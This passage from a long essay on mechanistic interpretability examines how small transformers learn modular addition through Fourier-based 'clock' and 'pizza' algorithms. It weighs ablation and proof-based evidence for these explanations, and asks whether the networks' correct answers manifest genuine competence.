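If we treat the neuron as squaring this total, its output includes the wave cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2*φ*). The neuron then adds to the score of each candidate *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* + 2*φ*). Its output weights have twice the phase of its input weights, a pattern that both Yip and colleagues and He and colleagues found in trained networks. Multiplying the two waves gives

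½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4*φ*).

The first term is the score required in step 3. The second is an error that depends on the neuron's phase, so a single neuron doesn't reliably indicate the answer. But the phases of different neurons are spread evenly around the circle. When the network adds up many neurons, the errors cancel, while the first term accumulates because it is the same for every neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

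Some errors do not cancel, because squaring also produces *u*² and *v*², which leave weaker scores favouring 2*a* and 2*b* as answers. He et al. proved that when a network of this kind uses all frequencies equally, the false peaks are half as high as the true one, so the right answer still scores highest. These leftover scores are related to a variant of the algorithm that researchers call the "pizza".

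Yip and colleagues describe the same cancellation as a way of estimating an area. One can approximate the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, and in their networks, which add modulo 59, each neuron supplies one rectangle. With infinitely many neurons the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(½*w*(*a* + *b*) + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

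where *φ* runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is again the score from step 3, apart from the constant ⅔. A real network has a few hundred neurons divided among its frequencies, so it gets close to this value without reaching it.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) builds such a network by hand, setting the weights of a ReLU network to cosines, with separate random phases for *a* and *b* and an output phase equal to the sum of those two phases. As the number of neurons grows, the probability that the network gives the right answer tends to 1. The separate phases also make the leftovers from *u*² and *v*² cancel. The proof allows any non-zero frequencies, even the same one for every neuron, so in principle one circle is enough if the number of neurons is unlimited.

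### What a stored table lacks

Unlike the algorithm, a table that holds only the 3,830 or so training answers does not connect one sum with another. If 55 + 71 and 56 + 70 are both in the table, both entries are 13, but they are stored separately.

In the algorithm, the two sums reach the same point on every circle by the end of step 2, and the calculation is identical from then on. More generally, the scores depend only on *a* + *b* − *c*. In the ideal version with equal weights, the right answer scores 5, its neighbours score −1.97 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59, for all 12,769 pairs. The procedure is the same whether or not a pair was in the training set.

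The algorithm still needs to store the position of each number on each circle. But these are facts about single numbers, and the network reuses them. It uses the coordinates of 55 for all 225 pairs that contain 55, just as a person uses 5 + 1 = 6 in many longer sums.

A wrong entry in the table, like one on the reciter's list, makes only one answer wrong. But if someone gave 55 the coordinates of 56 in the embedding, the algorithm would get every sum with 55 in it wrong. Each answer would be one step too high, except for 55 + 55, which would be two steps too high.

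Nanda and colleagues note that memorizing takes more capacity with every extra training example, while the general solution stays the same size. A larger modulus requires more stored positions, but far fewer than the number of entries in a full table. With modulus 401, each circle has 401 positions, while a full table has 160,801 entries, one for each pair of numbers.

Much of the algorithm would also work for multiplication. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trains networks on both addition and multiplication modulo 113. As with the modulus of 97, multiplying the non-zero numbers follows the same pattern as addition, here modulo 112. A network could multiply them by placing them in a suitable order around circles of 112 positions and adding angles as before. The embedding and output weights would need new positions, but the rule for combining two angles would stay the same.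 A table of sums would not help, because it contains only answers and no rule to reuse.

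## Evidence that this algorithm produces the answers

To meet the manifestation condition, the network must produce its correct answers through the Fourier multiplication algorithm, not merely contain it. High accuracy is the weakest evidence that it does so, and experiments that alter the network are the strongest.

### Accuracy on unseen sums

The standard network gets nearly all of its 8,939 held-out pairs right, compared with about 79 for blind guessing and about 2,700 for memorization that ignores the order of the inputs.

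*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* describes a run that looks like this kind of memorization. Its baseline network first adds the two inputs' embeddings, so it can't distinguish *a* + *b* from *b* + *a*. It memorized 20% of the sums modulo 97, then stayed at about 19.9% held-out accuracy for thousands of steps. The paper calls this near chance, but chance with 97 answers is about 1%. Reversed pairs would explain the figure, since about a fifth of the held-out pairs appear in reverse order in the training set.

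Near-perfect held-out accuracy rules out guessing and stored answers, but it doesn't identify the method. A network that found the ordinary sum and subtracted 113 when necessary would get the same score. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that proving accuracy by checking every input treats the network as a black box.

### Waves throughout the network

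Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence that their network uses Fourier multiplication. The first three are measurements of the finished network made with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers with no pattern generally contains all 56 frequencies.

The first evidence is that waves of a few frequencies appear in every part of the network. Only six frequencies are significant in the embedding, and five of them are the key frequencies. The single-frequency formula for each attention head explains 98–99% of the variance in the share of attention given to *a*. Of the 12,769 wave components that the logits could contain as a function of both inputs, only 20 are of significant size, and all 20 belong to the key frequencies.

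Such regularity is very unlikely to arise by chance, but a wave can be present in a network without affecting its answers. The sixth frequency in the embedding seems to be an example, because later parts of the network make no significant use of it.

The second line of evidence concerns the map from the 512 neurons to the logits. Nanda and colleagues reproduced the whole map, with an error of less than 0.55% of its size, using ten "directions" that correspond to the cosine and sine of the five key frequencies. Each direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons. For each direction, a single wave in *a* + *b*, such as cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)), explains between 93% and 98% of the variance in the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Step 2 of the algorithm should produce these waves.

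The formula from steps 3 and 4, a weighted sum of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five key frequencies, explains 95% of the variance in the logits. It has only five adjustable numbers, one weight per circle, and there are more than 1.4 million logits to fit (113 candidates for each of 12,769 pairs).

The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The formula uses sines and cosines of *a* and *b* and products of two of them. Neurons also affect the logits mainly at their own frequency. The 44 neurons with frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency.

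In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) call these first three lines of evidence "primarily observational". This evidence shows that the network's activity correlates with the algorithm's formulas. The formula for the logits leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, and in principle that 5% could decide which answer scores highest.

### Removing and replacing parts

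The fourth line of evidence comes from ablations, which can test for two properties. As Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain, part of a network is necessary for a task if removing it makes performance worse, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone. Nanda and colleagues tested for both, and these were their main results:

| Change to the finished network | Held-out loss |
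|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the waves in *a* + *b* in the neurons | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

The last row tests necessity. Its loss of 5.27 is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Removing the key frequencies from the logits has a similar effect and reduces performance to chance. Doing this to networks of the same design trained from four other random starting points raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

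The second- and third-to-last rows test sufficiency. The key frequencies account for 40 of the 12,769 wave components in the logits, and removing all the others lowers the loss by 70%. The average probability of a wrong answer falls from about one in four million to about one in 14 million. The network was already right almost every time, so this makes no practical difference, but it shows that the other components weren't helping. Keeping only the ten directions halves the loss.

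One test replaces the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from the formulas. The loss rises by only 3% and accuracy doesn't change. A stricter version keeps only the waves that depend on *a* + *b*, and the loss falls by 77%. The altered neurons then have the same activity for 55 + 71 as for 56 + 70, so they can't store separate answers for the two pairs.

Removing any one of the key frequencies also raises the loss significantly. This shows that each frequency is necessary for a low loss, but the right answer may still score highest without it. In the ideal algorithm with equal weights, 13 still scores highest for 55 + 71 if frequency 52 is missing. Its score drops from 5 to 4, while the scores of 29 and 110 rise from 2.59 to 3.24. Its lead shrinks from about 2.4 to at most 0.76, so a small error elsewhere is more likely to change the answer.

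Showing that a network does worse without one part means little unless removing other parts is harmless. Removing all the attention heads raises the loss to 24.3, but any method of adding would fail without them, because only attention can carry information about *a* and *b* to the equals sign. Li and Subramani found a similar problem in five language models. They identified the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered for each of six tasks, but removing the parts identified for one task hurt performance on that task about as much as removing the parts identified for another. The key frequencies pass this check, because removing any of the other 51 frequencies does no harm.

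The ten directions make up nearly the whole map from neurons to logits, so removing them would make the network fail whatever algorithm it used. The network's failure without them therefore supports Fourier multiplication only in combination with the earlier finding that these directions carry waves in *a* + *b*.

### How far to trust the ablations

To remove a part of a network, a researcher has to replace its value with another, and the choice of replacement matters. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes in method can greatly alter how well an explanation scores. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. The part's average value is usually safer because using it removes only what varies between inputs.

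In the standard network, the list of numbers at the equals sign is the same for every sum before attention adds anything, so it contains no information about *a* or *b*. Yet when Nanda and colleagues set this starting list to zero after the attention layer, the loss rose to 19.1, because the neurons need the list as a fixed background to work normally. Replacing it with its average would have changed nothing, since the average is the list itself. The tests on key frequencies don't remove a fixed background, because a wave averages to zero over the full table, so setting it to zero is the same as setting it to its average.

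Other unnatural states are harder to avoid. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that swapping single coordinates between natural states will usually produce an unnatural one eventually. For example, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and corresponds to no number. Such a state can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the network normally never uses.

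An experiment can give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) showed this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", they used a common method that searches for a direction in the network that controls the answer. When the planted pathways were of the kinds that are easier to detect, 81–100% of the method's successes came mainly through them. In unmodified versions of three of the models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of a similar problem, though the test could miss some kinds of hidden pathway.

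This worry largely doesn't apply to the ablations in the table, because they take place late in the network. They alter either the logits or the neurons' outputs, and the logits are computed from those outputs by fixed multiplication and addition alone, so no later neuron can switch on in response to an unnatural state. The worry would apply more to a change to the embedding or the attention layer, since its effects pass through the neurons.

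Backup mechanisms can also make an important part look unimportant when it is ablated. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer at a time from a language model with seven billion weights and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. Redundant parts can escape detection altogether, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. In the modular addition network, no later layer is left to compensate after these ablations. A backup working alongside the algorithm would have kept the answers right when the key frequencies were removed, but performance fell to chance.

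The tests on logit frequencies filter the whole table of 12,769 pairs at once, so the filtered scores for 55 + 71 depend partly on the network's scores for other pairs. Suppose a network scored the right answer highly on its training pairs and gave every candidate zero on the rest. Filtering would spread the right answers to other pairs with the same sum, and the network would seem to generalize. This doesn't seem to have happened here, since the network still failed the test while it was memorizing. The ten-direction test avoids this problem because its directions come from the weights and apply to each pair separately.

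A loss is also an average over many sums, whereas manifestation concerns one answer at a time. In the sufficiency tests, the average is low enough to show that the network still gets every held-out answer right. With only the ten directions left, the losses on all 8,939 held-out pairs add up to about 0.0011. No pair's loss can be negative, so none can exceed that total, and the network must give each correct answer a probability of at least about 99.9%.

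The necessity tests don't support the same inference, because an average loss of 5.27 could come from a mixture of wrong and right answers. The table is finite, so a researcher could list every pair the network still answers correctly, though some of those answers would be right by luck. Checking every input removes sampling uncertainty, but the intervention can still put the network in an internal state it wouldn't normally reach. That risk is limited because little of the network lies beyond the point of intervention.

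### From ablation to manifestation

Even a perfect ablation shows only that removing the ability causes failure, not that the success manifests the ability. In Turri's story of Watson and Holmes, Watson's belief about the murderer's limp would have been false without his competence, because Holmes would have had no reason to kick the murderer. Watson's competence is therefore necessary for his success, but his success doesn't manifest it.

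Watson's competence fails a test of sufficiency, as it should, because he ends up with a false belief if we keep his competence and remove Holmes. The network passes, since it still answers correctly when only the key frequencies or the ten directions remain.

Sosa's archer is a harder case. In still air, the archer's skill is enough to hit the target. Without that skill, an arrow shot through the two gusts would miss. The skill is both necessary and sufficient in these tests, yet the actual shot succeeds by luck. To detect this, we would have to follow the arrow's path. The equivalent for a network is to check its intermediate steps as well as its answer.

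Palumbo and colleagues divided both Nanda and colleagues' network and the algorithm into three stages, which produce the coordinates of the inputs, the coordinates of the sum, and the final answer. They translated between the network's activations and the algorithm's cosines and sines using linear formulas fitted on the training pairs. Keeping the translation simple matters because, as Liu and Chen note, a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm.

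The team then checked whether the network's intermediate values agreed with the algorithm's, and whether the network still gave the same answer when the algorithm's values replaced its own. They tested each stage separately and also in sequence, because small errors in early stages could build up. They found no mismatches on the held-out pairs, and put the mismatch rate below 0.034% with 95% confidence, which is the bound that 8,939 matches out of 8,939 would give.

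This agreement depends on how strictly one compares the second stage, where the network produces the coordinates of *a* + *b*. Palumbo and colleagues counted two sets of coordinates as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the network and the rest of the algorithm. When they instead rounded the coordinates to one decimal place, the values failed to match on almost every pair. So the network's intermediate values have the same effect as the algorithm's cosines and sines without being exactly equal to them. This limits how precisely the algorithm describes the network. It matters less for manifestation, which requires the answer to come about through a process of this kind, and the replacement tests directly support that.

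Each neuron makes an error that other neurons cancel. The errors cancel because of the trained weights, which are the same for every sum, so the cancellation is part of the network's method of adding and not luck. Someone might object that this is the network's own version of the two gusts, but the second gust could easily have failed to blow.

The network might still answer the training pairs from memory, if it kept its stored answers after learning to add. Nanda and colleagues reasoned that memorized answers would be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key frequencies should leave them mostly intact. They measured the loss on the training pairs with those five removed, and it rose as the network learned the algorithm, then levelled off. The finished network therefore seems to depend on the algorithm even for most of the training pairs, though the loss is an average and could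 hide a few stored answers.

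## How complete and how unique the explanation is

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) says that researchers have "fully reverse-engineered" the algorithm for modular addition. Judging by the ablations, this is close to true of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, though they didn't explain how its MLP layer works. Later researchers found networks that add just as well by other means. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) warns that speaking of "the addition circuit" in the singular conceals something important. If the networks differ, evidence that one of them answers through competence may not apply to the others.

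### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention, like Nanda and colleagues' network, and the other had fixed attention, which always gave the two inputs equal weight. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly, but the kind with ordinary attention used Fourier multiplication, or the "clock", while the kind with fixed attention used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the "pizza".

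The clock algorithm adds two angles, while the pizza algorithm averages two points. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 2 from the centre. The midpoint of 12 and 4 also lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every answer has its own line through the centre, and the regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. To add two numbers, the network has to find which slice their midpoint is in.

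On a circle with step angle *w*, the two methods give candidate *c* these scores:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 1 when the inputs are equal and shrinks towards 0 as they approach opposite sides of the circle. The pizza method is weakest when the inputs are opposite. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Modulo 113, the factor for 0 + 56 at frequency 1 is only 0.014.

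Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. Their main measure, "distance irrelevance", compares how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same *a* − *b* to how much it varies across all pairs. It is near 0 if *a* − *b* determines the logit, as in the pizza. A second measure, "gradient symmetry", compares the effect of a small change in *a*'s coordinates with the effect of the same change in *b*'s. The effects are equal if the network averages the two points, but generally differ if it multiplies their coordinates, because the effect of moving one point then depends on where the other is.

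| Measure | Ordinary attention (clock) | Fixed attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetry | 33% | 99% |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

The intact pizza network makes no errors because it has extra circles at twice the main frequencies. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are close together on the circle with twice the frequency. For 0 + 56 modulo 113, doubling the frequency from 1 to 2 raises the factor from 0.014 to 0.9996.

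When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, the networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly. Some networks seem to use both methods, the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Nanda and colleagues' network may be one of them, since its attention heads multiply waves at only two of its five key frequencies.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments met a strict criterion for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other can produce such loops, so some of these networks may still use waves. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study.

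Networks trained on other tasks show the same variety. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Inside the MLP layer

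In the pizza algorithm, the MLP layer has to turn the midpoint's angle, *w*(*a* + *b*)/2, into *w*(*a* + *b*). Zhong and colleagues checked the layer's output for every pair of inputs and confirmed that it does this, but the check doesn't explain how. Yip and colleagues found that the layer does it by numerical integration, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle. In their main network, the sum of these areas differs from the exact integral by only 3–5% on average.

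Yip and colleagues also explained why their networks' logits looked more like the clock algorithm's. The networks had fixed attention and should have used the pizza algorithm, yet the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula only 86%. Most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logits. For nearly opposite inputs, cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) is close to −1, so the term raises the right answer's logit where the pizza algorithm is weakest. In the part of the logits that comes from the |*x*| half of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 85%.

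A good fit between the clock formula and the logits is therefore weak evidence that a network is a clock. The clock formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits of Nanda and colleagues' network, but that figure alone would not distinguish a clock from a pizza that corrects its own weak spot.

The integration account also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and training pairs. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output weights had the same main frequency. Of those 100, 78 had output phases that were reliably twice the input phases, and 54 had phases that were spread roughly evenly.

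He and colleagues, who studied the network for addition modulo 23, also worked out which errors the neurons' majority vote leaves behind. If we treat a neuron with phase *φ* as squaring its input, its contribution to the score of candidate *c* is proportional to

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + 2 cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4*φ*)].

The vote cancels the last two terms in the brackets. Three neurons are enough for this if their phases are 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Doubling these phases gives 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and multiplying them by four gives the same three angles in a different order. In both cases, the three waves are equal in size and spaced a third of a turn apart, so they add up to zero.

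The factor in front of the brackets does not cancel, because it is the same for every phase. It is the square of the pizza's extra factor, and multiplying it out gives

cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = ½ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*a* − *c*)) + ¼ cos(*w*(2*b* − *c*)).

The last two terms are the false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*, so these peaks have the same source as the weakness on opposite inputs. For addition modulo 23 with two different inputs, summing over all 11 frequencies gives the right answer a total of 5.25, each false peak 2.375, and each of the other 20 candidates −0.5.

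### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all carry out one abstract algorithm. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem lets us identify a number modulo 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Suppose the answer to a sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 5. The first remainder limits the answer to 1, 4, 7, 10 or 13, and the second limits it to 2, 7 or 12. Only 7 is in both groups. Mathematicians call such groups of equally spaced numbers cosets.

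A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, so it has no useful cosets. But placing the numbers on a circle can still group them approximately. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on all land on the same point, because six steps make one full turn. With modulus 67 and the same frequency, 6 lands just beside 0, and 12 lands just beside 6. The numbers 61 and 55 land on the other side of 0. A neuron that responds strongly to 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 6 and 61, and a little less to 12 and 55. These neighbours on the circle form an approximate coset.

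Nanda and colleagues' network finds the answer to 55 + 71 this way. At frequency 14, the approximate coset around the right answer is 110, 5, 13, 21 and 29, and the other frequencies rule out all but 13.

McCracken and colleagues also proved that a network needs few circles. Suppose it has modulus *n* and uses *m* frequencies chosen at random, all with equal weight. There is at least an even chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than *δm* if

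*m* > 2 ln *n* / (ln(π/*δ*) − 1),

where *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the lead. With *δ* = 0.1 and modulus 113, four frequencies are enough. A modulus ten times as large needs only six, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of *n*. The number of frequencies in trained networks followed a logarithmic curve closely, for both prime and composite moduli.

Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding are an exception. They learn about *n*/2 frequencies, as the network for addition modulo 23 did. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why this happens or how many neurons each frequency needs.

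McCracken and colleagues describe the networks at a more general level that leaves out how the two inputs are combined, so their argument doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish clocks from pizzas. They compare this to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their description is still specific enough to require neurons that respond to neighbouring numbers on a circle. In most of the settings they tried, they could replace the first layer's neurons with fitted waves of this kind without any loss of accuracy.

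### Proofs as a measure of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues propose a single measure of how much of a network an explanation covers, which fitted formulas and ablations don't give. They use the explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation should allow a much shorter calculation while keeping the guaranteed accuracy high. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

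Such a proof can work as follows:

1. Use the explanation to construct an idealized version of the network.
2. Calculate a minimum for the right answer's lead over every wrong answer in the idealized version.
3. Calculate a maximum for how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

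Gross and colleagues tried many proof strategies on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that uses part of the explanation takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95% accuracy. The shortest proofs take a few million operations, but the best of them guarantees about 70%. The main obstacle is small errors that the explanation doesn't cover, because a proof has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in the real network.

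Checking every pair is easy for modular addition, so the point of a compact proof would be to measure how good the explanation is. Yip and colleagues obtained a bound for the MLP layer of their network, but not for the accuracy of the whole network. They proved, without checking every pair, that the error in the numerical integration is at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3–5%. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the layer, but the gap between the bound and the actual error shows that it doesn't capture why the errors stay so small.

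Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used explanations of networks to prove lower bounds on their accuracy at a related task, combining permutations of five objects. They trained 100 networks on this task, one of those on which Power and colleagues first saw grokking. Researchers had already published two competing explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues proposed a new one and used it to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time that checking every pair of permutations would take. Their proof based on one of the older explanations gave a lower bound of 0% for every network.

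The new explanation also guaranteed little or nothing for about half of the networks, although those networks were accurate. Wu and colleagues inspected them and found that many didn't have the structure the explanation described. A failed proof can therefore reveal a gap in understanding, but a proof can also fail because its assumptions are too cautious.

Wu and colleagues also repeated ablations that earlier researchers had used to support the older explanation, but on a network where they knew that explanation could not hold. The results again supported it. Passing those ablations was therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have counted strongly against it. The evidence for the addition network is stronger because it includes replacing the network's intermediate values with the algorithm's, stage by stage. It still does not prove that the algorithm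 accounts for the network's accuracy.

### When the tools hide the algorithm

Nguyen shows that the order in which researchers listed the numbers had made networks that multiply modulo a prime seem to lack a comparably simple method. Using that order, earlier studies had found waves of every frequency in the networks' embeddings, with none standing out.

Powers give the right order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every non-zero number once. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 is 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 7 therefore amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6.

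Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, using the same design and settings as Nanda and colleagues' network. With the numbers in their usual order, none of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at a single frequency. With the numbers sorted by discrete logarithm, 496 neurons did, and four key frequencies stood out in the embedding. About 80% of the networks trained from other random starting points showed the same mechanism.

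Nguyen took the order of the 112 numbers from the multiplication table rather than fitting it to the network. This matters because an analyst who could choose any order might find waves in almost anything. Starting from a different suitable number instead of 3 only renames the frequencies. The evidence is weaker in that it consists of measurements of the embedding and neurons, without ablations like those for addition.

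Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Multiplication Beyond Groups* for composite moduli, where discrete logarithms don't cover every number. The usual explanation in terms of rotations requires every multiplication to be reversible, but modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 give 12, so 12 and 3 don't determine the other factor. Chen and colleagues trained a network on multiplication modulo 165 and sorted the numbers by the largest factor they share with 165. Multiplication within each class is reversible, and in the larger classes a few frequencies accounted for over 94% of the variation in the embedding.

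When researchers find no clear algorithm in a network, they may be looking at it in the wrong way. The multiplication networks' high accuracy on held-out pairs was good evidence that they had a general method, even before anyone could say what it was.

### When a different method is a different competence

A success can be creditable to a performer's competence even if other performers succeed by different methods. Sosa requires a competence to have a basis in the performer, but not the same basis in everyone who has it. A right-handed archer and a left-handed archer can both shoot aptly. Likewise, a clock network and a pizza network can both produce a correct sum through competence in modular addition.

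A network can succeed through competence even if no one can describe its method exactly, just as people could add long before anyone studied how the brain does it. Whether an answer manifests a competence depends on the process that produced it. Researchers do need to know something about that process to tell whether the answer manifests a competence, and how much they need to know depends on the sum. For held-out pairs, near-perfect accuracy is enough to rule out guessing and recall. For training pairs, they have to know enough about the method to test whether the answer depends on it. Nanda and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether, for example, a three-layer network whose embedding contains no circles answers training pairs through competence.

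The description can be wrong about details that don't affect the network's success. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs idealized ReLU networks from cosine waves, square waves, and a combination of the two. All three reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows, so someone who mistook a network's square waves for cosines could still be right about why the network can add.

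Two methods are different competences when they differ in which tasks the performer can do, or under what conditions. By this standard, an intact clock network and an intact pizza network have the same competence in addition if both get the whole addition table right. The clock withstands damage better. With only three circles left, the pizza fails on about 9% of the sums and the clock on none. Whether that matters depends on the conditions the competence is supposed to cover. For Sosa, a performer's condition belongs to the shape of a competence. A network with most of its circles removed is in poor shape, like an archer with an injured arm, so its failures would not take credit away from the intact network.

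The standard also needs a description at the right level of generality. "Gives the correct remainder" is true of the clock and pizza methods, but also of a table that stores all 12,769 answers. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is more useful here because it covers both methods but excludes a table of unrelated entries.

A weakness in the method sometimes leaves a gap in the competence itself. For example, a pizza network with modulus 12 and only one circle works on an ordinary clock face. The midpoint of any two opposite hours is the centre, so the network has to give the same answer for all twelve ordered pairs of opposite hours. If that answer is 8, it gets 1 + 7 and 7 + 1 right by luck and the other ten wrong, though it may be competent at all the sums of hours that aren't opposite.

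## How the algorithm replaces memorized answers during training

Nanda and colleagues' network answers its training pairs correctly from about epoch 1,400 to the end of the run. During that time, it changes how it produces those answers, but its training accuracy doesn't reflect the change.

### Two measures of progress

To see the change, Nanda and colleagues repeated two ablations from their study of the finished network on versions from earlier in training. Both ablations start by splitting the logits into waves.

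- Restricted loss is the network's loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the five key frequencies. It is low when the algorithm can give the right answers without help.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose the five key frequencies and keep everything else. It is low when the network can answer those pairs without the algorithm.

Excluded loss covers only the training pairs because the network has no memorized answers for the others. Both measures could be calculated only after training, since Nanda and colleagues got the five frequencies from the finished network.

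The two measures divide the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The training and held-out losses barely move during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, so training seems to have stalled. Meanwhile, the network depends more and more on the key frequencies, even for pairs it has already memorized. The algorithm is largely in place by epoch 9,400, and held-out accuracy jumps only after that.

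A network can contain a working method of addition and still get held-out sums wrong, because memory and the algorithm both add to the same logits. Memory has no stored answer for a held-out pair, and its scores happen to favour some wrong candidate. For example, if memory puts that candidate 6 points ahead of the right answer and the algorithm puts the right answer 4 points ahead, the wrong answer wins by 2. If memory's contribution later shrinks to 3 points and the algorithm's grows to 5, the right answer wins by 2. For a training pair, both favour the right answer, so the same changes only reduce its lead from 10 points to 8. Gradual changes inside the network can therefore correct many held-out answers in a short time without changing the training answers.

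### Why weight decay favours the algorithm

In the main run, the sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) shows how this could work in a model with only two weights. The model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 = 2.

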